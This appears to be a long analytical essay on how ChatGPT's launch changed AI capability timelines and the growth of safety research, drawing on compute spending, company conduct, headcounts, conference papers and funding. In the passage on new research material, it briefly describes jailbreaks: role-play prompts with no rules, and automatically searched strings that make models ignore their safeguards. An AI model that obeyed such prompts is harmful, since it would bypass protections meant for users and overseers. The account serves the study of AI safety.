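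Training compute may have stayed on trend only because of ChatGPT. Epoch estimates that the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year, or about 150-fold over four years. Before the launch, OpenAI was losing heavily on very little revenue, and investors seem unlikely to have covered a 150-fold rise in costs for a company that mainly sold developers access to its models. Cheaper computing helped only a little. If compute grows fivefold a year while costs grow 3.5-fold, each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much each year, and the rest of the growth has to come from higher spending.

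This is the best argument for a large *T* from the spending figures, but it depends on what would have replaced ChatGPT. If a rival chatbot or GPT-4 had brought in the same customers between 3.5 and 8.5 months later, the money would have arrived that much later too. In the meantime, Google, Microsoft and Meta could have paid for several more generations of models out of their existing profits. Training costs were also low enough in 2023 that even OpenAI, with billions from Microsoft, was unlikely to fall behind the straight-line trend. Keeping to that trend therefore probably required some popular product by about 2024, but not ChatGPT in November 2022.

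Model ability began to improve faster 22 months after ChatGPT's launch because of a new training method. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, on which eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since that release, while models without this training improved by 6 points a year.

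ChatGPT may also have sped up the arrival of reasoning models. These models need a lot of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI had much more money for experiments in 2024 than in 2022. But OpenAI had been doing reinforcement learning research since its early days. Only evidence from inside the company could show that the method arrived sooner because of ChatGPT's success, and none has come out.

### Serving users and training stronger models

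A large part of the computing power bought since 2022 is used for inference, which means running trained models to answer users' questions, for example. This work does not bring AGI closer, so the rise in chip sales overstates the increase in computing power used to advance frontier AI.

OpenAI gives the clearest view of computing growth because it has published how much electrical power its chips draw, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 103,000, then 386,000, then 1.7 million H100 equivalents, a 17-fold rise in two years. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing for inference and about half for research and training, a smaller research share than in 2024. Most of the research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

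Half of 1.7 million is still around 870,000, more than eight times the size of OpenAI's fleet two years earlier, so serving users has not left research short of computing power. At other companies the split is less clear. Epoch estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used roughly 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they all divided it as OpenAI did, their research and training took 10 to 15% of the total. Google DeepMind and Meta would add to that, but a large part of the world's AI chips are used for other work, such as choosing advertisements or running other companies' software.

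Users pay for research indirectly. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew more than ninefold between 2023 and 2024, and investors value a company partly by its customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. No company could fund that with only grants and donations.

Popularity also creates a problem for the laboratories, because users and researchers compete for the same chips. Epoch's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated in 2026 that demand for model output was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing three- to fourfold. When chips are short, a company with a billion users has to either disappoint them or delay experiments. OpenAI's falling research share between 2024 and 2025 suggests that it sometimes put users first. This may have slowed capabilities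 research a little compared with a world in which laboratories had the same money but fewer customers, although they would have had less money without those customers.

### What a break can show about cause

A break in a data series shows that something changed at about that time, but attributing it to ChatGPT requires ruling out other causes, and there were several in 2023. GPT-4 came out fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, Nvidia was increasing its supply of H100s in the same months, and the chip market was recovering from a slump. Because companies report quarterly and orders can take months to fill, no statistical method will separate the effects of two product releases fifteen weeks apart. Epoch dates its capital spending trend from GPT-4, while Kress dates Nvidia's growth from ChatGPT, and the figures are consistent with either starting point.

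Comparing companies is a bit more informative than comparing dates. Microsoft increased its capital spending in 2023, while Amazon's cloud business and Meta did not. If public excitement over ChatGPT had been the main driver, all three should have responded, since all were exposed to it. Unlike the other two, Microsoft had a partnership with OpenAI, its own chatbot business to supply and early access to GPT-4. This suggests that the cause was the partnership, which began in 2019, before ChatGPT's launch.

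Most of the 2023 boom would also have followed a similar product released some months later. If the launch caused a third of the surge in chip sales, it put chip supply about four months ahead. Chips are only one input, and many are used to run products for users, so *T* would probably be a month or two. The one-third share is a guess. If none of the surge would have happened without the launch, chip supply would be the full eleven and a half months ahead, which is far more than Christiano or even Habryka proposed.

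A head start in spending may not last. Epoch AI finds that the five big companies' cash spending on property and equipment has grown about 70% a year since GPT-4, while the cash their businesses generate has grown about 23% a year. On those trends, spending overtook cash around the third quarter of 2026, after which the companies have to run down savings, borrow or sell shares to keep up the pace. A boom that starts a few months early also reaches this limit a few months early. If the limit slows spending, a boom that began later would catch up, and part of the launch's head start would disappear before AGI arrived. That won't happen if lenders are willing to keep funding the growth.

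### Google's reviews and the release of Bard

Company conduct is better evidence of causation than any of these data series, because the people involved gave their reasons at the time. In January 2023, weeks after Google's "code red", the New York Times described a company slide presentation with plans for more than 20 new products that year and a version of its search engine with chatbot features. Google had also set up a "green lane" to shorten the reviews in which staff check products for fairness and other ethical problems. According to the presentation, the company would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

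In April 2023 the New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the release of Bard because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to people who spoke to the paper, Jen Gennai, who directed the group responsible for these reviews, removed the employees' recommendation from the review document and played down the risks. Bloomberg reported the same month that Gennai had overruled a risk evaluation which found that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. One employee who tested the bot called it a pathological liar, and another said its advice on scuba diving would probably lead to serious injury or death.

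Gennai disputed this account. She told the Times that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. In both accounts, the reviewers advised against release and their advice was left out of the final document. The dispute is over whether giving that advice was part of their role. Google released Bard cautiously by the standards of the time, with a waiting list and only in the United States and Britain.

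After holding LaMDA back for nearly two years, Google released Bard, a free chatbot built on a small version of it, sixteen weeks after ChatGPT appeared, even though Bard still gave wrong answers. Nobody could have caused a catastrophe with Bard, but its release matters for racing because it shows how quickly Google relaxed its release procedure. It is hard to see Google doing this in March 2023 without a rival's success. A rival chatbot in the spring or summer would presumably have caused the same rush, so ChatGPT's launch brought the rush forward by 3.5 to 8.5 months, as it did public attention to AI.

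### Microsoft's hurry began earlier

When Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "the race starts today" and told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. The Times reported in April that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, had written to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Schillace thought the first company to market would win in the long run, even if it was sometimes only weeks ahead.

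Yet some of the pressure came before ChatGPT. Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles, had about 30 members in 2020, and Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that an executive told the team at the time of that cut that Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. It also reported that Microsoft had since laid off the rest of the team. Microsoft kept a separate office that writes its responsible AI rules.

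Microsoft was already hurrying in October 2022, more than a month before the launch, and this seems to have come from seeing OpenAI's unreleased models. The capital spending figures fit this explanation, since Microsoft moved first. The launch made the race public and spurred Google to respond. But Microsoft already planned to put GPT-4 into its search engine, which would have alarmed Google in 2023 even without ChatGPT, probably within months.

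### *Decoding Intentions* and the price of restraint

The best-known criticism of the launch on these grounds appeared in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it mainly for governments that want to convince one another of their intentions. Its subject is costly signals, which CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* explains as pledges or actions that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. Without the risk of such a loss, a rival has no reason to believe a promise.

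One of the paper's case studies covers OpenAI and Anthropic. With GPT-4, OpenAI published a "system card", a long account of the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. The paper argues that ChatGPT, released four months earlier, had overshadowed this signal by creating urgency at other companies, which then tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews, as with Google's green lane. The paper is more favourable to Anthropic, which held Claude back until another company had released something similar. Anthropic thereby gave up revenue that it could not recover later, which the paper classes as an instalment cost, and avoided adding to the corner-cutting.

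The paper helps explain why Google's reviews weakened, but it adds no evidence about what Google did beyond the newspaper reports it cites. Google gave up little by keeping to its published principles and review process while no competitor was selling a chatbot, and it could loosen them within weeks by its own decision. They were not costly signals in the paper's sense, so OpenAI had no reason to rely on them and Google's own staff could not enforce them. Anthropic's restraint was costly, but it didn't work as a signal either, because Anthropic hadn't told OpenAI that it was waiting, and a rumour about Claude was enough to make OpenAI hurry.

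Toner was a director of OpenAI when the paper came out, and the Times reported that Altman complained to her that it criticised the company. The criticism is mild and takes up a few pages, so the paper is hard to see as a partisan attack. But its judgement about conduct comes from someone who had already clashed with OpenAI's management, and it doesn't address whether Google would have built a green lane a few months later anyway.

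### Tighter limits on publishing

The race probably slowed its participants in one respect, by leading them to publish less of their research. Google's researchers had published their work freely for years, including the 2017 paper on the transformer, the type of neural network ChatGPT uses. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told staff in February that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report", published in March 2023, also left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, giving competition and safety as reasons.

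Ben Cottier guesses that OpenAI saved its followers about six months by publishing GPT-3. If secrecy after 2022 delayed followers by even a fraction of that each time a company withheld its methods, it would offset some of the weeks that the extra money gained, and *T* would be smaller than the spending suggests. Secrecy would do less to slow the leaders, who know their own methods, and engineers who change jobs take a good deal of knowledge with them.

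Safety researchers outside the companies also lost this information. To work out why a model deceives its users, they need to know how its developer trained it, and from 2023 the developers of the strongest models often would not tell them. Secrecy therefore reduced *S* as well as *T*. The loss to *S* was greatest among researchers at universities and small non-profit groups, who would have had to give up their independence to get the details by joining a company.

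## Growth in safety research after the launch

AI safety has grown a great deal since 2022, with more people, more institutions and much more money. The big machine learning conferences now accept hundreds of papers a year on subjects that few researchers studied in 2020. Only part of this growth counts towards *S*, the added safety work, because the field was already growing quickly when ChatGPT came out, and GPT-4 soon followed.

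### Headcounts in 2022 and 2025

Stephen McAleese made the most detailed headcounts, one in September 2022, two months before the launch, and another in 2025. McAleese uses team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to guess how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on AI safety at each organisation in the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) put the field at about 600 technical FTEs and 500 non-technical ones, who work on governance, policy and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022.

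On these figures, technical staff grew by 26% a year after the launch, hardly faster than before. The curve McAleese fitted to technical staff from 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year. In a comment on a 2024 forum post, he recalled that his 2022 estimate of the growth rate was 28%.

McAleese's count of non-technical staff grew by 71% a year, from about 100 FTEs at the end of 2022 to 489 in 2025, but much of that rise comes from a broader list. Of the 489 FTEs, 294 work for groups that already existed at the end of 2022. Some of those groups did grow, but others were already doing work that he had not counted or had counted more strictly. The 2025 table includes 15 FTEs at the AI Now Institute, whose managing director wants attention on present harms, not on AGI. It also includes 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a member of staff replied that perhaps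 a quarter of the work was about advanced AI. The fivefold rise is therefore too high, and a doubling or tripling seems more likely.

### Why the headcounts cannot show a break

McAleese did not know how many people each group had employed in past years, so for his graph of growth he assumed that every group had its 2025 staff from the year it started. For example, the graph includes Google DeepMind's 30 technical FTEs from 2010, the company's first year. A commenter who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on catastrophic risk from AI then, compared with about 50 in the graph, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

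This assumption hides the kind of change the launch might have caused. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and is listed with 40 technical FTEs. If it had hired 30 of them in 2023 with money ChatGPT's success had attracted, the graph would still show them in 2021. Adding up the published table in this way gives 386 technical FTEs at the end of 2022, although McAleese counted about 300 at the time. Growth from 386 to the 604 active in 2025 is only 16% a year.

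McAleese's earlier forecast is more useful. He made it in 2022, before the launch, so it is the closest thing available to a counterfactual baseline for technical staff. He assumed that each group had grown steadily since its founding, fitted a curve to the totals and extended it. The curve reaches 484 technical FTEs in 2025, 120 fewer than he later counted.

But his 2025 list is also longer. A commenter noticed that McAleese's total for 2016 had risen from under 50 to over 100 between the two versions. McAleese put this down partly to the new assumption about past staff and partly to groups he had missed the first time. Some of the 120 extra people in 2025 must also have been in the field in 2022 without being counted. The others joined between 2022 and 2025, when GPT-4 and several rival chatbots came out as well as ChatGPT, so ChatGPT could account for a few dozen of them or almost none.

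The same commenter thought that if McAleese kept discovering older groups at this rate, the 2025 count was probably too low by 50% to 100%. The field would then be larger than counted, but that would not show when it grew.

### When new groups started

Founding dates avoid the problem because a group's starting year does not depend on its current headcount. The table shows how many groups on McAleese's lists started in each year and how many FTEs those groups had in 2025.

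| Year | New technical groups | Their FTEs in 2025 | New non-technical groups | Their FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | 24 | 4 | 68 |
| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| 2020 | 3 | 20 | 2 | 15 |
| 2021 | 9 | 110 | 2 | 26 |
| 2022 | 14 | 122 | 4 | 41 |
| 2023 | 10 | 136 | 7 | 88 |
| 2024 | 15 | 83 | 11 | 96 |
| 2025 (part) | 5 | 24 | 2 | 11 |

The jump in new technical safety groups came in 2021 and 2022, when founders started 23. They started 25 in the next two years, a difference that could easily be chance. The 2023 figure also partly reflects earlier plans. METR, which tests what models can do and is the largest private group listed for 2023, began in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center. Anyone ChatGPT prompted to start a laboratory would have needed some months to find colleagues and money, so 2024 is the fairer test. Founders started one more technical group that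 year than in 2022.

The pattern is different for non-technical groups. Between two and four started each year from 2018 to 2022, with no upward trend, followed by seven in 2023 and eleven in 2024. The eleven include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is as old as the field. McAleese's tables show MIRI ending its technical research and starting advocacy in 2024, so it changed direction and was not a new group. Without MIRI, 6 groups started in 2021 and 2022 and 17 in 2023 and 2024. If each group had been equally likely to start in either pair of years, a split at least this skewed toward the later pair would occur about once in 60 times.

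Governments account for much of the growth. Of the 184 non-technical FTEs at groups founded in 2023 and 2024, 85 work for the European Union's AI Office and the British and American institutes. The new private groups include PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign for limits on AI development and together have about 30 FTEs. Campaigners need the public to have heard of AI, so these two groups probably owe more to ChatGPT than any laboratory does.

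McAleese will have missed some groups that closed years ago and some very new ones, so the table undercounts groups in both the early and the latest years. Neither omission would explain why governance groups multiplied in 2023 while technical groups did not.

### Papers from outside the field

Lists of safety organisations leave out most universities. McAleese suspected in 2024 that academic safety research had grown faster than the specialist organisations, and publication data support this.

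The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses a machine learning model to identify safety-related articles in a database of hundreds of millions. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that AI safety research grew 315% between 2017 and 2022. The following year's edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, reports 312% growth between 2018 and 2023, with an especially big jump in 2023. Both editions put safety at about 2% of all AI research. The first period ended before ChatGPT had any effect, and the second included its first full year, so their nearly equal growth suggests that safety research grew no faster in 2023 than in 2018. ETO's definition of safety is very broad, including algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable AI, so its figures are little guide to research on catastrophic risk.

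A narrower series does show a break in trend. Researchers used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, by its title and abstract, separating safety papers from those on fairness, truthfulness and general capabilities.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
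| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% |

The timing of the growth fits ChatGPT's launch well, but it fits GPT-4's release equally well. Papers for two of the three 2023 conferences were due by the end of January 2023, so 2024 is the first year in which most accepted papers could have come from projects begun after ChatGPT.

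The papers' subjects are better evidence of what caused the growth than their dates. Across all years, about 40% of the safety papers were on alignment training, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or safeguards. This work makes most sense when the public can use chat models and people are trying to make them misbehave. The boom in these subjects probably required a popular chatbot, but it did not have to be ChatGPT. If the growth had started 3.5 to 8.5 months later and continued at the same pace, there would have been roughly 80 to 190 fewer safety papers in 2024.

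Most of the new authors come from outside the established safety field. In 2019, a known safety organisation or funder backed five of the nine safety papers, but in 2026 only about 150 of the 954 that could be checked had such backing. This shift is the best evidence that the chatbot boom drew in people who would otherwise have worked on something else. It also explains how McAleese's list of technical groups could change so little while the literature grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2024.

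It is unclear how much these papers reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Commercially useful work, such as a paper on stopping a chatbot from swearing, can count as safety research. Across the whole period, the classifier found only 34 papers on scheming and deception and nine on control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. However, the series leaves out preprints and blog posts, where much of that work appears. Authors may also have started to call work "safety" that they would have called "robustness" in 2020.

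### The money arrived late

AI safety lost one of its largest funders nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX went bankrupt and its Future Fund shut down. The fund had given about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, according to McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder in most years, gave money more slowly, at $46 million in all of 2023. Recipients had to return some of the Future Fund's later grants.

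ChatGPT launched in the same month that FTX collapsed, and the two events pushed safety research in opposite directions, so yearly counts cannot separate their effects. FTX money may have helped start some of the 14 technical groups founded in 2022, and its loss may explain why only ten were founded in 2023. In that case, ChatGPT might have prevented a larger drop, and a flat trend would hide its effect, but nobody has evidence that this happened.

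Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is mostly funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Its grants on catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that these grants had not "increased much yet" in the year after the launch (Berger, 2024). He blamed a shortage of staff, whose number had only doubled while the grants grew sevenfold. He acknowledged that this left the organisation unable to take up all the opportunities created by the new interest in AI.

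Open Philanthropy decided to roughly double its catastrophic-risk spending over the following years, though apparently not in response to ChatGPT. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the organisation decided to review its budget in the autumn of 2022, after its assets had lost almost half their value. The collapse of FTX then more than halved the funding Berger expected from other donors, which made each remaining dollar more useful.

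ChatGPT was a "more complicated consideration" in Open Philanthropy's thinking about its giving. Public interest meant that AI risk no longer lacked attention, which by Open Philanthropy's usual reasoning weakens the case for giving. However, other donors were still not paying for the work, and new laws, summits and institutes made success look more likely. Open Philanthropy had not expected so much public interest, though the technology itself did not surprise it. Berger personally had come to expect AI to transform the world more than he had before, which made avoiding bad outcomes seem more important to him. He attributed his change of view to continued rapid advances in AI, without singling out ChatGPT.

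The large sums came much later. The figures below are not strictly comparable, because funders define safety work differently.

- In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $46 million to AI safety on McAleese's count, and $63.6 million in 2024, when the major funders together gave about $111 million.
- Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its own 2024 commitments at $168 million, counting security and training programmes for newcomers.
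- *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a summary of the main funders, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026. All the funders it lists gave about $550 million in 2025 and expected to give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting.

Philanthropic funding thus rose sharply two to three years after the launch. Coefficient Giving explains its increase by saying that transformative AI may arrive soon, which is a judgement about the models of 2025 and 2026. ChatGPT more plausibly caused part of the rise through the wealth it created. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give $250 million in 2026. Berger (2026) wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the AI boom "seems poised to drive a surge of new philanthropy". This money comes from the same boom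 that increased *T*, so anyone who counts it in the launch's favour also has to count the investment that produced it against the launch.

Companies also gave grants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a $10 million fund in October 2023, and OpenAI announced another $10 million that December. McAleese estimated the cost of the safety teams inside OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the London start-up Conjecture at $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). Without commercial success these companies could not have paid for teams of that size, though Anthropic and DeepMind would presumably have had some safety researchers whatever OpenAI did.

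### Teachers are scarcer than students

Money and interest lead to research only if someone can train the newcomers. The usual way into the field is now a fellowship of a few months under an experienced researcher. The best-known programme, MATS, began in 2021. By late 2023 one organiser thought recruiting more applicants had become less important because places were so hard to get. Many fellowships now accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, between 2,000 and 2,500 people are due to finish one in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the whole field by McAleese's 2025 count.

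Employers complain that they cannot find enough senior researchers to supervise all the junior applicants. If so, the applicants whom ChatGPT brought in during 2023 added less to that year's research than their numbers suggest, since many could not get in and most of the others took places that equally able people would have filled. Their main contribution comes later, because someone who entered the field in 2023 could be supervising others by 2026, when supervisors are scarcer than money. Early interest in the field therefore has an advantage that extra funding in 2026 cannot replace.

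### Governments and open letters

The British government was the first to commit money. On 24 April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, nearly five months after ChatGPT's launch and six weeks after GPT-4's. It had already announced the taskforce in a foreign policy review in mid-March, about when GPT-4 came out, so officials must have started planning it earlier, when public attention was on ChatGPT. The early plans were as much about building British capability in large models as about safety. The emphasis on catastrophic risk grew over the next few months, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November.

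That institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, is the largest organisation on McAleese's lists, with 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs. ChatGPT seems to have prompted the taskforce, while GPT-4 and the warnings that followed did more to turn it into a safety institute. One forum member who was about to join the institute had not expected governments to take AI seriously, and credited GPT-4 with making them do so. Mainly for this reason, the member lowered their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from around 30% to around 25%.

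The American institute followed the British one in November 2023 and is much smaller, with about ten FTEs on McAleese's list. It came out of an executive order and a summit a year after ChatGPT's launch, so a direct link to ChatGPT is hard to show. The EU's AI Office, listed with 50 FTEs, enforces the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, before ChatGPT's launch. In 2023, legislators greatly expanded the act's rules for general-purpose models, with ChatGPT very much in mind, and the office needs people who understand frontier models because of those rules.

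The US National Science Foundation's $20 million programme of safety grants for 2023 and 2024 was probably not a result of either release. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million, and arranging a joint federal programme takes longer than the few weeks between the launch and the start of 2023.

The two open letters of 2023 are easier to trace. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk since 2014, published the first on 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release. The letter called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. GPT-4 explains the letter's timing and threshold, but much of its complaint was about an "out-of-control race" over "recent months", which had begun with ChatGPT and the responses of Google and Microsoft.

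The Center for AI Safety organised the second in May, a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also signed. He had just left Google and was telling interviewers that the newest language models, especially GPT-4, had changed his mind about how soon machines might outdo people. For Hinton at least, the abilities of newer models mattered more than ChatGPT's popularity.

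The organisations behind both letters existed before the launch, and Open Philanthropy was already funding the Center for AI Safety. Berger thinks that without this earlier work, fewer knowledgeable people would have been ready to help and policymakers would have moved more slowly. ChatGPT may have created the audience in 2023, but the people who used it had spent years preparing, so neither accounts for the whole response. The number of people involved is also small relative to the headlines. Groups that started in 2023 and 2024 had 117 more non-technical FTEs in 2025 than groups that started in the previous two years. If ChatGPT brought governments' response forward by only a month or two, the same shift in the work of 117 people comes to perhaps 10 to 20 person-years.

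### Something new to study

Safety researchers already had a realistic system to work on before the launch, though its defenders sometimes argue that the launch gave them one. By Altman's account, the model behind ChatGPT had been open to developers for about ten months. A commenter on a 2023 forum thread wrote that safety researchers knew about text-davinci-002, were doing good work on it, and did not seem to work very differently after ChatGPT. The commenter thought they had lost time because of the launch.

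ChatGPT was in some ways a worse research tool than OpenAI's API. At first people could use it only through a web page, which is a poor way to run thousands of test questions. OpenAI did not sell developers access to the chat model until 1 March 2023, when it charged a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003. The low price made large experiments affordable for university groups, and OpenAI had little reason to cut costs so much before it had millions of users.

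ChatGPT also did not help interpretability researchers, who study the inside of models. Interpretability is the largest branch of safety research at the three conferences, with 657 of the 2,328 papers. It requires a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and OpenAI never released ChatGPT's. Open models mattered far more, above all LLaMA, which Meta gave to researchers in February 2023 and which leaked publicly within about a week.

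ChatGPT helped one line of safety research by providing training data for an open model. In March 2023, researchers at several American universities trained Vicuna, an open chatbot based on LLaMA, on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. In July, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used Vicuna to search automatically for strings of characters that make a model ignore its safeguards, and found that many of these strings also worked on ChatGPT. The search required a chatbot whose weights they could read. However, two weeks before Vicuna, a Stanford group had trained a similar open model, Alpaca, on outputs from text-davinci-003, so this research could have gone ahead without ChatGPT, though probably with a weaker open model.

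ChatGPT led millions of people to try to break a chatbot. Within days of the launch, users had found that asking it to play a character with no rules could get it to answer questions it would otherwise refuse, and much of the red-teaming literature drew on these tricks. No laboratory could have hired enough testers to discover as much. Safety researchers could already study GPT-3.5 through an API, but ChatGPT let them study a model in public use, including how people misused it. Because of ChatGPT, many academics who had never opened an API account decided that safety research was worth their time.

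## Measuring safety and capabilities growth on one scale

Both safety and capabilities research grew after ChatGPT's launch. Whether safety's position improved depends on the measure used, which could be absolute numbers of people or papers, growth rates, safety's share of all AI work, or the total safety work done by the time AI becomes dangerous.

### Four readings of the same papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) counted the safety papers and all other papers accepted at the three leading machine learning conferences. Between 2022 and 2025, safety papers rose from 48 to 744 a year, and all other papers from 4,950 to 11,505.

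| Yardstick | Result | Which side gained |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute numbers | 696 more safety papers a year, 6,555 more of everything else | Everything else |
| Growth over three years | Safety 15.5-fold, everything else 2.3-fold | Safety |
| Safety's share | From 1.0% to 6.1% | Safety |
| Total before AI becomes dangerous | 1,215 safety papers in 2023–25, plus whatever follows | Depends on the date |

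"Everything else" is a loose stand-in for capabilities research, since it includes papers on fairness and truthfulness.

Comparing headcounts reverses the conclusion about growth, because the safety field appears to have grown more slowly than the capabilities field. McAleese's counts imply that technical safety staff grew by 26% a year after the launch, while a commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the capabilities field was growing by 30% to 40%. If capabilities staff grew by 35% a year, the ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff fell by about a fifth in three years, even though safety staff doubled.

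Growth and share can also give different impressions of the same dataset. In the broad literature that ETO tracks, safety research quadrupled in five years but still made up only about 2% of AI research, which was growing too. Safety articles average 28 citations, compared with 16 for all AI articles, so counting citations instead of articles would raise safety's share to about 3.5%.

Safety's share of research is also easy to distort, because companies choose what to publish. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. It found safety's share rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, the reverse of what their reputations would suggest. But a commenter pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site, which the program seems to have missed.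 Another commenter thought the method couldn't work at all, because companies publish little of the research that improves their best models.

That second objection matters for judging the launch, because companies published less after it. Suppose a company has 100 research projects, ten of them on safety, and stops publishing half of the other 90. Safety's share of its published work rises from 10% to 18%, even though the company is doing no more safety research than before.

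The right measure depends on what kind of problem safety is. If every new model brings new faults in proportion to the effort that went into building it, safety's share matters, because safety staff have to keep up. The total work finished in time matters more if the problem is closer to finding one reliable method. Absolute numbers are most useful for judging whether a field is big enough for its task. A comment under McAleese's post puts the size of the Human Genome Project at about 3,000 researchers, a rough figure from ChatGPT. A field of 300 growing by 25% a year would come close to that in ten years.

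Only total safety work, measured in researcher-years, puts both effects of ChatGPT's launch in the same unit. More recruits increase that total, and an earlier arrival of dangerous AI reduces it by leaving less time for research.

### Counting researcher-years

Suppose a field has N researchers and grows at a continuous rate g, meaning that growth compounds at every moment instead of once a year. After t years it has N × e^(gt) researchers. Adding up their work over T years gives the total:

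W = N(e^(gT) − 1)/g

In the formula, g is the natural log of one plus the annual growth rate. Growth of 21% a year gives a g of ln(1.21), or 0.191, and growth of 25% a year gives 0.223.

As an illustration, suppose there were 300 researchers at the end of 2022, about McAleese's count, and that their number was growing 21% a year, the slope of McAleese's curve. Suppose also that the launch raised growth to 25%, a figure chosen only to show how the calculation works.

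If dangerous AI had been ten years away, the field would have done about 9,010 researcher-years of work by then without the boost. With the boost, it reaches that total after 9.15 years, so dangerous AI could have come about ten months earlier without any loss of total work. If dangerous AI had been five years away, the total without the boost would have been about 2,510 researcher-years. With the boost, the field reaches that total after 4.72 years, so the boost offsets only 3.4 months of acceleration.

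Halving the time available cuts the allowance by two thirds because the extra growth has less time to compound. The extra growth adds about 250 researcher-years (10%) over five years and about 2,160 (24%) over ten. With eight years available, which matches Metaculus's current date for the harder AGI question, the allowance is about seven months.

The starting headcount cancels out. If McAleese's 2022 count missed half the field, every total would double but the allowance in months would stay the same. Other assumptions matter much more.

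| Assumption | Months paid for, ten years to go | Months paid for, five years to go |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rises from 21% to 25% for good | 10.2 | 3.4 |
| Growth rises from 21% to 22% for good | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Growth rises to 25% for two years, then returns to 21% | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Growth would have risen to 25% anyway, 6.7 months later | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| As in the first row, but doubling the staff yields only 1.4 times the research | 6.8 | 2.0 |
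| As in the first row, but work is worth half as much for every two years before dangerous AI | 14.2 | 5.2 |
| As in the first row, but each researcher does three times as much in the final year | 12.0 | 4.6 |

The row with the 6.7-month delay uses the same baseline as the estimates of how far the launch shortened timelines. If a rival chatbot would have drawn the same people into safety research 6.7 months later, the launch started the field's faster growth sooner but did not raise its long-run growth rate. This leaves the field about 2% larger from then on. That offsets less than a month of shortened timelines, and the central guess is that the launch shortened them by a month or two. On these assumptions, the launch slightly reduced safety work on net.

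A small permanent rise in growth would reverse that result. With ten years to go, less than one extra percentage point would make up for two lost months. With five years to go, it would take a little over two points. The counts of technical groups and staff are far too rough to show whether growth rose by that much.

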